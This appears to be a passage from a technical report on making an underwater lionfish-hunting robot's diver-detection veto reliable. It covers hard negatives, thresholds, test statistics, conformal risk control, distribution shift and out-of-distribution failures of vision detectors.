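| YOLOv8-n | 0% | 0.551 | 0.508 | 63% | 29% |
| YOLOv8-n | 20% | 0.704 | 0.582 | 75% | 45% |
| YOLOv11-m | 0% | 0.491 | 0.529 | 70% | 60% |
| YOLOv11-m | 20% | 0.704 | 0.630 | 77% | 48% |

With 20 percent empty images in training, both detectors raised fewer false alarms and found more objects overall. They seem to have become better at telling a bottle from a glint on the water, much as the network in the worked example learned to tell a rubber edge from a fish. If the empty images had only lowered all scores, the detectors would have found fewer objects.

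Beyond 20 percent empty images, recall declined steadily in both detectors, and false alarms increased again. Grimmer and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to dilution, meaning that as empty images take up more of the training set, the detector trains relatively less on real objects and reports them too rarely. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Images with objects make up a smaller share of each update, although a full pass through the training set still includes all of them.

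The increase in false alarms is harder to interpret because the researchers also added empty images to the test set, from none at 0 percent to 393 at 40 percent, which created more chances for a false alarm. This makes the improvement as the share rose to 20 percent more impressive, and the deterioration after that less certain. They also trained only one model for each setting, so the best share could well differ on another river, or even in another run.

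With 20 percent empty images, the larger detector's overall recall rose by ten points, but its recall for wood fell from 60 to 48 percent. That drop should worry anyone who relies on a diver class. Wood was rare in the training set, with 424 marked pieces against 8,978 of rubbish, and divers will be rare in most training sets for a machine built to target something else. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since boats were almost as rare as wood and the detectors found them all. Still, a developer who adds empty images and checks only overall recall could make the veto worse without noticing.

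Grimmer and colleagues then tried to improve detection of the rarer classes by giving more weight in the loss to classes with fewer examples. The share of wood detected rose from 48 to 83 percent with the larger detector and from 45 to 59 percent with the smaller. Precision fell, from 0.704 to 0.593 in the larger detector and to 0.642 in the smaller. The researchers preferred the unweighted version because its overall scores were better. A robot's developers should probably prefer the weights for divers, since mistaking a lionfish for a diver would only make the robot miss that fish.

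### Hard negatives in a much larger system

In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of hard negatives on a far larger scale. SAM 3 is a program from Meta that takes a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines every matching object in a picture. Its hard negatives are phrases that match nothing in a picture but led an earlier version of the program to outline something. The researchers trained lighter versions of SAM 3 with different numbers of these phrases per image.

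| Hard negatives per image | Judging whether the object is present (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Outlining objects that are present (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The program became much better at judging whether an object is present, and three quarters of the gain came from the first five phrases. Carion and colleagues write that all their measures improved, but the score for outlining objects that are present changed by at most half a point, and not steadily. Their hard negatives taught the program when to outline nothing but did not make it noticeably better at finding what is there, as the gradients would lead one to expect.

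These figures show no sign of dilution, even though negatives make up 88.5 percent of the image-and-phrase pairs in the main training set. One likely reason is that a picture without a striped cat still contains other things with their own phrases, so a negative doesn't use up an image that could have shown an object. The negatives were also hard, while the river negatives were whatever the camera recorded on two February days.

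SAM 3 also has a separate output that bears on vetoes, the presence score, which estimates whether the requested object is anywhere in the picture. The program multiplies this score by the score of each candidate object. Training gave slightly better results when pictures without the object adjusted only the presence score and not the candidates' scores, with an outlining score of 65.5 instead of 64.2. Apparently, lowering every candidate's score in every negative picture slightly harms the detection of real objects, and a separate output avoids this.

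The presence score can also suppress a correct detection. Suppose the program outlines a half-hidden diver with a score of 0.95 but gives "diver" a presence score of only 0.3. The product, 0.285, falls below a threshold of 0.5, so the program doesn't report the diver. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found a large effect on seven tasks outside the usual object categories. SAM 3 correctly returned nothing for 99.6 percent of absent things, but it returned an answer for only 35.9 percent of those present. When the researchers fixed the presence score at 1, it returned an answer for 90.5 percent of the things present but correctly returned nothing for only 22.4 percent of the absent ones.

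SAM 3 is presumably much better at finding people than at these tasks. But a veto depends on detecting people who are present, so a program that is very good at returning nothing is poorly suited to it. Additional training on these tasks largely removed the conflict. SAM 3 then returned an answer for 98.2 percent of the things that were present and correctly returned nothing for 87 to 89 percent of the absent ones. A team that wants to use such a program for a veto would therefore do well to train it further on its own pictures of divers.

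### Exclusions stated in words

Vision-language models such as SAM 3 link pictures with text, so they may make it possible to exclude divers by naming them, without any pictures of them. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) tried a version of this in *NegAS* with YOLO-World, a detector that looks for whatever categories a user lists.

They gave a large language model the names of the target categories and asked for things that look similar but are something else. From more than 200 suggestions they kept those that resembled the targets in appearance, and of these they chose the 20 furthest from the targets in meaning. The names, or negative labels, then served two purposes. During training, they directed the detector's attention to parts of the background where a confusing object might be, and the loss pushed the target scores there towards 0. In use, the program subtracts the highest score for any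 negative label from the highest score for any target:

S = max(target scores) − max(negative-label scores).

Suppose a striped swim fin scores 0.70 for "lionfish" and 0.60 for "swim fin". The difference is 0.10, so the program rejects the fin. A real lionfish with scores of 0.85 and 0.15 has a difference of 0.70 and passes.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95 percent of real targets, then counted how many other objects it also accepted. With 20 everyday categories as targets, the rate of wrong acceptances fell from 21.3 to 9.9 percent on one collection of pictures and from 48.8 to 23.3 percent on another. Tuning the detector's text input to the target categories, without negative labels, lowered the rates only to 13.9 and 47.0 percent. The negative labels account for about a third of the drop on the first collection and almost all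 of it on the second.

Increasing the number of negative labels from 20 to 30 made the rates rise again, to 15.5 and 38.2 percent. The researchers made this comparison on the same two collections that supply their main results, so 20 labels may suit those collections better than others. They also found that negative labels worked better when applied only to the background. Applying them to the whole image during training raised wrong acceptances on the second collection from 23.3 to 32.2 percent, apparently because the labels interfered with the targets.

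The subtraction cannot stop a shot at a real lionfish beside a diver, because the program calculates the difference separately for each box. But if "diver" is on the list, the detector also computes a "diver" score for the diver's box, and a developer could use that score to veto the shot instead of subtracting it.

Writing the exclusion as a sentence, such as "a lionfish with no diver nearby", works much less well. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built NegBench, a set of about 79,000 examples, to test how such models handle words like "no" and "not". They concentrated on CLIP and its relatives, which convert pictures and sentences into lists of numbers and compare them. In one test, the model had to pick the correct description of a picture from four. The best CLIP model they compared scored 39 percent, while guessing would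 give 25 percent.

On one collection, CLIP was right 82 percent of the time when the correct description stated what was in the picture, but 3 percent of the time when it stated what was not. Alhamoud and colleagues found that this was because CLIP turns a sentence about an object and its negation into almost the same list of numbers. "No diver" is therefore close to "diver", and a search for scenes without divers may well return scenes with them. Larger versions of CLIP did no better. A related model, trained specifically on negation, did separate the two, but it gave nearly identical numbers to all negated sentences, whatever the object, so it could hardly have told "no diver" from "no rock".

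More suitable training data helped. The researchers took about 10 million pictures with captions, had a language model write new captions that also mention absent objects, and trained CLIP further on them. For part of this training they used the softmax and cross-entropy loss from the start of this section, with one correct caption and three hard negatives for each picture. Accuracy on the four-way test rose from 39.2 to 54.4 percent, though the model still chose the wrong description almost half the time. Further training on the original captions had lowered accuracy to 34.7 percent, so the improvement must come from the negated captions, not from extra training alone.

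Newer models than CLIP, which answer questions in full sentences, also have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that they did substantially worse when a question contained a negation. As models got larger, the results first became worse and then better, which gives some hope for the largest ones. In its review of earlier work, *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still describes the problem as unresolved, and suggests that it may stem from how these models compare pictures with text as well as from a shortage of examples.

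A robot's developers can avoid most of this difficulty by prompting the detector for "lionfish" and "diver" separately and applying the "not" in the veto, where it has an exact meaning.

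## From a detection to a withheld strike: the firing rule and its error rate

The firing rule and its veto fit into a single condition. Let s be the lionfish score of the fish the robot is aiming at, and m the highest diver score anywhere in the image, with m = 0 if the detector has drawn no diver box. The robot may fire only if

s > a and m < b,

where a is the threshold for fish and b the threshold for divers. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the robot may shoot a fish that scores 0.95 unless some box in the picture has a diver score of 0.3 or more.

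### Setting the diver threshold

Suppose a team tries four values of b on 1,000 images that show a diver and 1,000 that do not. In every image the robot has a lionfish in its sights. The counts are invented.

| Diver threshold b | Divers missed, of 1,000 | Needless vetoes, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 220 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 250 |

Lowering b from 0.7 to 0.3 protects 170 more divers and loses 56 shots. Lowering it further to 0.1 protects only 30 more divers and loses another 190 shots. Needless vetoes become common at low thresholds because the rule uses the highest diver score in the image, so one wrongly scored box is enough to block a shot. If a reef has 20 rocks in view and each has a 1 percent chance of scoring above b, the chance of a needless veto is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent.

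Suppose also that 15 of the last 20 missed divers have no box, so no value of b above zero protects them. At b = 0 the robot never fires, since m cannot be below zero.

Developers usually tune and compare detectors by average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall, but this is a poor guide to b. For example, one hypothetical detector finds 90 percent of divers with no false alarms but never finds the rest, so its average precision is 0.90 × 1.0 = 0.90. A second finds 99 percent, with one false alarm for every four correct detections throughout, so its average precision is 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.79. A team that chose by average precision would pick the first detector and miss ten times as many divers as it would with the second.

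Average precision also depends only on the order of the scores. If an update to the detector halves every diver score, average precision stays the same, but a diver who used to score 0.5 now scores 0.25 and no longer triggers a veto at b = 0.3.

Something similar happens with real data. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied detectors that find cars with a laser scanner. They chose a threshold for rejecting uncertain detections in clear weather and then used it in rain. The share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames, rose from 9 to 17 percent. Meanwhile a standard measure of how well the detector separates right from wrong detections, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, went from 0.844 to 0.856. Anyone watching that measure would have thought the detector was doing slightly better.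 (The rainy recordings also came from different places, so rain may not be the only cause.)

### One season of an invented robot

Suppose that over a season a robot is ready to fire at a lionfish 200 times while a diver is nearby, and that in 2 percent of these encounters the diver is in line with the fish. If the detector's recall on divers is r, the expected number of unsafe firings is

200 × 0.02 × (1 − r).

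With a recall of 95 percent, the expected number of unsafe firings per season is 0.2, or one every five seasons on average. In murky water, with a recall of 70 percent, it is 1.2. The chance of at least one unsafe firing in a season rises from 18 to 70 percent. All these inputs are invented, and measured recall on people varies widely with the detector and the conditions. The formula also leaves out other safeguards, such as a person who confirms each shot.

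Fifty such robots would be expected to fire unsafely 10 times a season in clear water and 60 times in murky water. A season-wide average can obscure how much of the risk comes from murky water. If a quarter of the encounters happen there, one robot would be expected to fire unsafely 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.45 times a season, with two thirds of that total coming from the murky-water encounters.

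The multiplication assumes that the detector misses divers in the line of fire as often as it misses other divers. This is probably too optimistic, because a diver behind a lionfish is partly hidden by it. The calculation should instead use the recall on divers in the line of fire. If recall on those four divers is only 60 percent, the expected number missed is 1.6, even if recall on divers in general is 95 percent.

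The same arithmetic gives the number of shots lost for each unsafe firing prevented by lowering the diver threshold, b. Lombardi and colleagues' harvester carries eight spear tips, so 250 dives would give it 2,000 shots. Assuming that no diver is near for any of them, the error rates in the table imply that lowering b from 0.5 to 0.3 loses 90 of these shots and prevents 0.28 unsafe firings, or about 320 shots for each one prevented. Going from 0.3 to 0.1 loses another 380 shots and prevents another 0.12 unsafe firings, or about 3,200 shots each. The robot could still catch many of those fish by trying again a moment later. Most people would presumably still prefer 0.1, although a team that considered only the catch would not choose it.

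### Why ten frames are not ten chances

A camera takes many pictures a second, so a developer could require ten frames in a row without a diver before the robot fires. If the detector misses a diver in 5 percent of frames, it might seem that it would miss the same diver in all ten with a probability of

0.05^10 ≈ 0.0000000000001,

or one in ten trillion. With a number like that, nobody would need to worry about the veto again.

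The multiplication is valid only if a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. But frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same diver in the same pose through the same water. Suppose that in 4 of every 100 encounters, silt hides the diver from the detector in every frame, and that in the other 96 the detector misses about 1 percent of frames at random. The miss rate per frame is still about 5 percent, but the chance of missing the diver in ten frames in a row is now 4 percent, and it would be the same for a hundred frames, because the silt is there in all of them.

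The ten-frame rule is worth having because it removes the random misses, but it also adds needless vetoes. With b = 0.3, the table gives a 6 percent chance of a needless veto per frame, which over ten frames could reach 1 − 0.94^10, or 46 percent. The real figure would be lower because false alarms also have shared causes, such as a rock that looks like a diver from one side. To reduce the 4 percent, the robot needs a second view or sensor that fails for different reasons. Sonar might help a good deal because it uses sound, but another camera in the same silt would add little.

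### How many encounters without a miss

Frames that depend on each other also distort tests. Suppose a tester puts a diver in front of the robot n times, on separate occasions, and the detector finds the diver every time. The true miss rate p need not be zero. If the encounters are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n.

The tester can rule out any p that would make this record very unlikely, say less than 5 percent likely. The boundary is where

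(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a tester who observes no misses in n independent encounters can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. A bound of 1 percent therefore takes about 300 encounters, and a bound of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Patel and Jung give the exact minimums as 299 and 2,995. If there is a single miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and a bound of 0.1 percent takes about 4,700 encounters.

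A short test can establish little about a detector's miss rate. For their reliability requirement, the WPI students planned four complete harvest cycles a day for seven days, without an electrical or mechanical failure. Even if a diver had been in view in all 28 cycles and the detector had detected the diver every time, its miss rate could still have been 10 percent.

Drug researchers face the same problem with side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three as a regulatory requirement there. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and a robot's tester should ask the same. If the tester counts diver encounters by searching the robot's log for detections, the count will omit every missed diver and recall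 will look perfect. Someone has to keep a separate record of when divers were present.

At 200 encounters a season, the hypothetical robot would take 15 seasons to reach 3,000. Encounters with a diver in line with the fish happen only four times a season, so reaching 3,000 of those would take 750 seasons. A team would therefore have to stage the encounters, removing the spear and asking divers to take up awkward positions.

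Counting frames is much quicker than counting encounters, but it is wrong because frames from the same encounter are not independent. At ten frames a second, five minutes of video gives 3,000 frames, but if they all show one diver, they amount to roughly one encounter. To measure how much this matters, Patel and Jung ran 240 tests of whether a threshold chosen in one condition stays within an error limit in another. When they treated each frame as independent, 168 of the tests gave a definite answer, but only 5 did when they treated each continuous recording as one unit, which they consider the correct way. They tested on part of nuScenes, a well-known collection of driving recordings. That part has thousands of frames but only 150 recordings, which is too few to establish even a 1 percent limit.

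The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose a team stages 2,700 encounters in clear water and 300 in murky water, with no misses. The bound on the miss rate is 0.1 percent for that mixture but 1 percent for murky water alone. The test gives no bound for night dives because it included none.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

Few detectors will detect all 3,000 divers, so a team may prefer to accept a small miss rate and use the data to set b. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that does this for any detector, including a bad one.

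The team first collects n encounters with divers that the detector did not see in training, known as the calibration set. It then decides on the highest miss rate it will accept, α. For each possible b it counts k, the number of calibration divers the detector misses at that threshold, and it takes the highest b for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 encounters and α = 5 percent, the detector may miss up to 49 of them. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next diver as a miss in advance. If that diver is no different in kind from the others, he or she is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. At most 50 of the 1,000 are misses, so the chance of missing the next diver is at most 5 percent.

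The method is general, but errors must never increase as the setting becomes more cautious. Missed divers meet this condition because lowering b can add vetoes but never remove one. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to object detectors, where developers have to choose two settings one after the other.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that marks polyps in pictures of the gut. They accepted a miss rate of 10 percent of the polyp area, calibrated on 1,000 images and checked the result on 781 others. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images, the average miss rate was 9.87 percent. The match is impressive, but dividing the images at random made the two groups alike, and the images a robot takes next season won't be a random sample of those it took last season.

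Even when the method works as intended, it guarantees the error rate only on average over possible calibration sets, so a robot calibrated on one particular set may exceed the limit and miss 6 percent of divers. Related methods, including the one Patel and Jung use, keep the error rate below the limit with a stated probability, such as 95 percent, but they need more data or a more cautious threshold.

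The guarantee is also an average over all divers. In the invented season, the diver is in line with the fish in 2 percent of encounters. The detector could miss every one of those divers and still keep its overall miss rate below the guaranteed 5 percent, but the robot would fire unsafely four times a season. The team can avoid this by calibrating separately on divers in the line of fire. For α = 5 percent, that takes at least 19 such encounters, with no misses among them, and for α = 1 percent, at least 99.

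A strict limit can also prevent the robot from ever firing. If α is 1 percent and n is 999, the detector may miss at most nine calibration divers. In the example above, about 15 in 1,000 divers have no box at all, so no threshold above zero meets the limit. The method then returns b = 0, and the robot never fires. The guarantee still holds, but the team needs a better detector.

### When the water changes

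"No different in kind" means that the calibration encounters and the next one must be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. Informally, if someone shuffled the records of all 1,000 encounters, there should be no statistical basis for picking out the new one. If the team calibrated in a pool in June and the robot hunts on a silty reef in August, anyone could pick it out. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which extends the method to rare and severe losses, still lists exchangeability as one of its main limitations.

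If the team knows how field conditions will differ from those in the calibration set, it can correct for the difference with weights. Suppose one calibration encounter in ten was in murky water, but half of those in the field will be. Each murky encounter then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each clear one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. If the detector misses 2 percent of divers in clear water and 20 percent in murky water at some threshold, the miss rate is 3.8 percent on the unweighted calibration set and 11 percent, the correct figure for the field, on the weighted one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the weights are known and bounded. But weights can't correct a calibration set that has no murky encounters, because there are none to count more heavily.

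For changes nobody has measured, they bound the increase in the miss rate using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sets of conditions assign to the same event. Their bound adds this distance once for every calibration encounter, so with 999 encounters even a small distance pushes it past 100 percent, where it is useless. If the encounters are independent, a simpler argument limits the miss rate to α plus a single distance, because the team has already fixed b when the new diver appears. In the murky water example the distance is 0.4, so a guaranteed miss rate of at most 5 percent becomes one of at most 45 percent, which is still too high to protect a diver.

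Three papers from 2026 refine these results but do not remove the difficulty. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* gives a guarantee that holds as calibration data accumulate, even when conditions change, but it assumes the weights are known. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* notes that large weights may require larger calibration sets, and that a full guarantee with estimated weights needs further work. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* does not claim that its theory covers changed conditions.

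*Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026), a medical study, is the closest of these to the diver problem. It certifies recall for organs known to be present in a scan and examines whether the certificate still holds for scans from other clinical settings. It warns that correcting for a different mix of images may not be enough, because the correct label for the same image may also change. Silt could have this effect on a reef, where a brown smudge is nearly always a rock in clear water but may be a diver in murky water.

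The remaining option is to test in the new condition, as Patel and Jung did. Treating frames as independent, they found that thresholds chosen for nearby cars often exceeded a 10 percent limit on wrong detections when applied to distant cars, as did thresholds chosen in clear weather and applied in rain. Thresholds chosen in the harder condition stayed within that limit in the easier one. A team should therefore probably choose b in the worst water it expects. This doesn't guarantee that b will work in easier conditions, because at a 1 percent limit one of the thresholds chosen for distant cars sometimes failed on nearby ones.

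When a transferred threshold met the 1 percent limit, it discarded at least 71 percent of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore want developers to report both the error limit a threshold meets and how many correct detections it keeps. Their limit applies to wrong detections, and they call for a second limit on missed objects, which may be the more dangerous error.

### Unknown hazards in a road-vehicle standard

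A team can test only the conditions it thinks of. Carmakers have the same problem, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard applies to mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, so it does not bind anyone who builds a lionfish robot, but it covers the kind of failure that matters here. Older safety standards concentrate on faults such as a broken wire or a programming error. A draft of the new standard (ISO, 2021) covers hazards in a system that has no such fault but fails to perceive its surroundings correctly, and expressly includes systems that use machine learning. An example would be a detector that works as designed but misses a diver in silt.

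The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazardous situations, developers look for the conditions that trigger the failure, change the design or restrict its use, and test again. Because they can't do this for a situation nobody has thought of, the standard requires them to show that the total risk from unknown hazardous situations is below a limit set in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the recommended ways to show this, including searching real traffic for new situations and testing a fleet of vehicles over a long time.

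The standard gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which can brake without reason and cause a rear-end collision. Such braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Developers take the average distance between those collisions from traffic statistics and calculate how far the test cars have to drive. Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes that the events are independent and occur at a constant rate. For the lionfish robot, showing that it makes no more than one unsafe decision per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours of hunting without one. That would be about 1,100 dives for the submarine the WPI students had in mind, which runs for 160 minutes on a battery.

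This approach is sensible because it measures how often unknown situations cause trouble without requiring anyone to list them. But it is expensive, and it has the same weakness as the guarantees above. Betschinske and colleagues found that the required test driving is often impractical. They reviewed ways of reducing it and concluded that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads. Patel and Jung point out that the standard's statistical example assumes a single environment and does not state what holds in another. Similarly, a thousand test dives on one clear reef would provide little evidence of how a machine would perform in a muddy estuary.

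ISO 21448 therefore also requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after release and check whether the estimated risk was right. Statisticians are working on methods for this kind of check, for instance in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025). With a veto, the more basic difficulty is finding out that an error occurred. A driver notices when a car brakes for nothing, but if a robot fails to detect a diver and the spear happens to pass wide, its log shows a normal shot at a lionfish. The manufacturer will learn of the error only if the diver reports it or someone reviews the video.

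## Why an exclusion learned from pictures may not cover unfamiliar ones

Training pushes a detector's scores towards the labels on its training pictures and sets no target for any other picture. The detector scores an unfamiliar diver with the same weights, applied to whatever stripes, edges and colours the picture contains. In the doctoral thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) traces the problem to the usual aim of training, which is to make few errors on data like the training data. Du writes that models trained this way give overconfident answers on unfamiliar data because the boundary between their classes is not conservative.

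### A drawing with two features

Suppose a network responds to only two features of an image patch: how striped it looks (s) and how many hard, straight edges it has (h). Both run from 0 to 20, so every patch is a point on a square sheet of paper, with s running to the right and h upwards. Lionfish cluster near the bottom, around s = 8 and h = 2. The developers' negative examples are divers with striped fins and metal tanks, who cluster higher up, around s = 6 and h = 8. Suppose training arrives at this raw lionfish score and converts it to a confidence score:

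z = 0.5s − h, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

| Patch | Stripes s | Hard edges h | Raw score z | Lionfish score p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lionfish | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Diver in striped fins, as in training | 6 | 8 | −5 | 0.01 |
| Diver in a soft striped suit, never shown | 16 | 2 | 6 | 0.998 |

The formula handles both groups of training pictures correctly, but it gives a diver in a soft banded suit, of the kind sold to deter sharks, a higher lionfish score than a typical lionfish. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would make the robot reject the typical lionfish and still accept the diver. More pictures of striped fins would hardly help, because their scores are already close to 0. A few pictures of the suit would help a great deal, but someone would have to anticipate the need for them.

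The gap can also disable the veto. If the raw diver score is the reverse, h − 0.5s, the diver in the soft suit gets a diver score of 0.002. The detector then makes both errors, a false target and a missed person, because its training images lacked one kind of picture.

A real network has thousands of features, and some of them would probably respond to the diver's mask or hands. But more features also leave larger gaps between the training examples. If each feature has ten levels, two features have 100 possible combinations and 20 features have 10^20, so a few thousand photographs of divers cover almost none of the combinations of 20 features.

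*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) uses a similar drawing to compare two ways of training. A network that learns to separate normal examples from a set of outliers does well if those outliers are fully representative, and badly if they all come from one side. A network that learns a compact region around the normal examples does well in both cases. According to the paper, though, compact regions work less well when the normal examples are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle.

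### Open-space risk

Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave this problem a measure in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They call the space far from any known example of the target "open space", and define the open-space risk of a classifier as

R = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier labels x "target" and 0 elsewhere, S is a large region that contains all the target examples, and O is the part of S that is open space. The risk is the share of the space labeled "target" that lies in O, where no example supports that label.

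In the drawing, let S be the whole sheet and let the threshold be 0.5. The network then accepts everything below the line h = 0.5s, a triangle with an area of 100. If the lionfish examples fill a circle of radius 1.5, they cover an area of about 7, so the open-space risk is about 93/100, or 0.93.

Scheirer and colleagues proposed adding a second, parallel line so that the classifier accepts only the strip between the two, and choosing both lines to keep the sum of open-space risk and training error low. If the robot accepts only raw scores between 0 and 4, it rejects the diver in the soft suit, whose score is 6. The accepted area shrinks to 64 and the risk to 0.89, which is still high because the strip extends beyond the lionfish. The robot would still accept a diver with s = 20 and h = 8, whose raw score of 2 is the same as a typical lionfish's.

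A small accepted region is desirable for the target class, since the robot then fires only at things that closely resemble known lionfish. It is dangerous for the diver class because it leaves out unfamiliar divers, who then cannot trigger the veto. Calling a detector "more conservative" is therefore ambiguous unless the class is specified. Most of the research below aims to reduce false detections, which suits the lionfish class much better than the diver class.

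### Why confidence can grow with distance

In the drawing, the lionfish score rises as a patch moves right, away from all the examples. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that something similar happens in ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The proof has four steps.

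1. As long as no unit switches between passing its number and replacing it, the whole network is a single linear formula. The number of units is finite, so there are finitely many on-off patterns, and the space of inputs divides into finitely many pieces with one formula each.
2. Each piece is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. Take a picture x and multiply all its colour values by a growing number α. The picture moves along a straight line and cannot leave a piece and later return to it. Since there are finitely many pieces, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
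3. In that last piece, the raw score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. Each raw score is now a straight line in α, and unless two of them tie for the steepest slope, one class pulls ahead of all the others.
4. The gaps between the leading class and the others grow in proportion to α, so the softmax gives the leading class a confidence that approaches 1.

With two classes and a gap of 0.2α, the confidence is 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50.

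The theorem does not establish which class a network will choose far from the training data. The network might classify a diver as a lionfish or as a rock, with high confidence in either case. By the same argument, if a detector gives each class a separate yes-or-no score, each score approaches 0 or 1, depending on its slope. If the diver score goes to 0, the detector misses the person, and its output shows no sign of uncertainty.

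Colour values also have a maximum, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the others, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore scaled up images of random noise until ordinary networks classified them with 99.9 percent confidence, then cut the colour values back to the permitted range. Networks trained on four different image collections still assigned more than 95 percent confidence to between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of the resulting images. No reef looks like random noise, but the experiment shows that the limited range of colours is not enough protection.

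Not every network behaves this way. Radial basis function networks compute their scores from the distance to stored training examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that as this distance grows, the networks' confidence spreads evenly over the classes. They described a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an important open problem.

They also tested whether negative examples help. Half of each training batch consisted of noise images, for which the network was trained to give all classes the same score. In one variant, they first altered each noise image slightly to raise the network's confidence as far as possible, then trained on the altered image. The results below are for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, so confidence in the top category cannot fall below 0.1.

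| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise as negatives | Altered noise as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs of 100 other categories | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

The noise examples worked perfectly on noise and partly on house numbers, but they made no difference for photographs of other things, the images most like the training photographs. In the second row, small changes to the noise defeated the simpler version. Divers and lionfish appear in the same water and light, through the same camera, so a diver is more like the images in the last row than those in the first. Easily obtained negative examples that are very unlike the lionfish photographs would probably do little to keep a robot from firing at a diver.

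### When the water stands in for the diver

An unfamiliar picture can also mislead a network when the object is familiar. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning" in 2020 for networks that rely on a feature that separates the classes in the training pictures but has little to do with the object. Most photographs of divers show blue water and a column of bubbles, so a network can lower its loss by raising the diver score whenever bubbles appear. A free diver holding their breath in green water may then get a low score, and so may a diver using a rebreather, which releases few bubbles.

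Test pictures from the same source won't reveal the shortcut, because they contain the bubbles too. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) measured what happens when such a shortcut stops working. They used Waterbirds, a dataset in which researchers pasted land birds and water birds onto pictures of land or water. The training set has 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water, but only 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land.

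The key figure is accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations. An ordinary network trained on the full set reached 74.9 percent. Without the 240 mismatched pictures, which make up only 5 percent of the training set, it reached 33.4 percent. That is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the background was leading it to the wrong answer. For a diver class, this is a reason to seek out a few hundred pictures of divers without bubbles, away from blue water, or beside a boat's hull before adding thousands more of the usual kind. Antaya and colleagues included free divers as well as scuba divers, which probably helped for this reason.

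Roder and Schweighofer's method creates the missing combinations. People mark which parts of 287 pictures show the bird, and a small network learns from these marks to separate birds from backgrounds in the rest. A second program fills the holes that the birds leave, and the training procedure pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. When the original data contained no mismatched pictures, the method raised accuracy for the worst combination from 33.4 to 92.2 percent. On a set of artificial pictures of four kinds of vehicle in four kinds of surroundings, it raised that accuracy from 9.5 to 87.2 percent.

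More general remedies did much worse. Heavy random alteration of the pictures, a standard way to make networks more robust, lowered the worst result on Waterbirds from 33.4 to 15.9 percent. Large ready-made models also had trouble. SAM 3 reached 38.0 percent and CLIP 31.5 percent, while Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, reached 70.6 percent when its prompt told it to ignore the background. CLIP did better on pictures of dogs, scoring 79.9 percent in the hardest test, compared with 64.3 percent for the swapping method. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are common in such models' training data. Divers are surely less common there, so a team should test a ready-made model on divers before trusting it.

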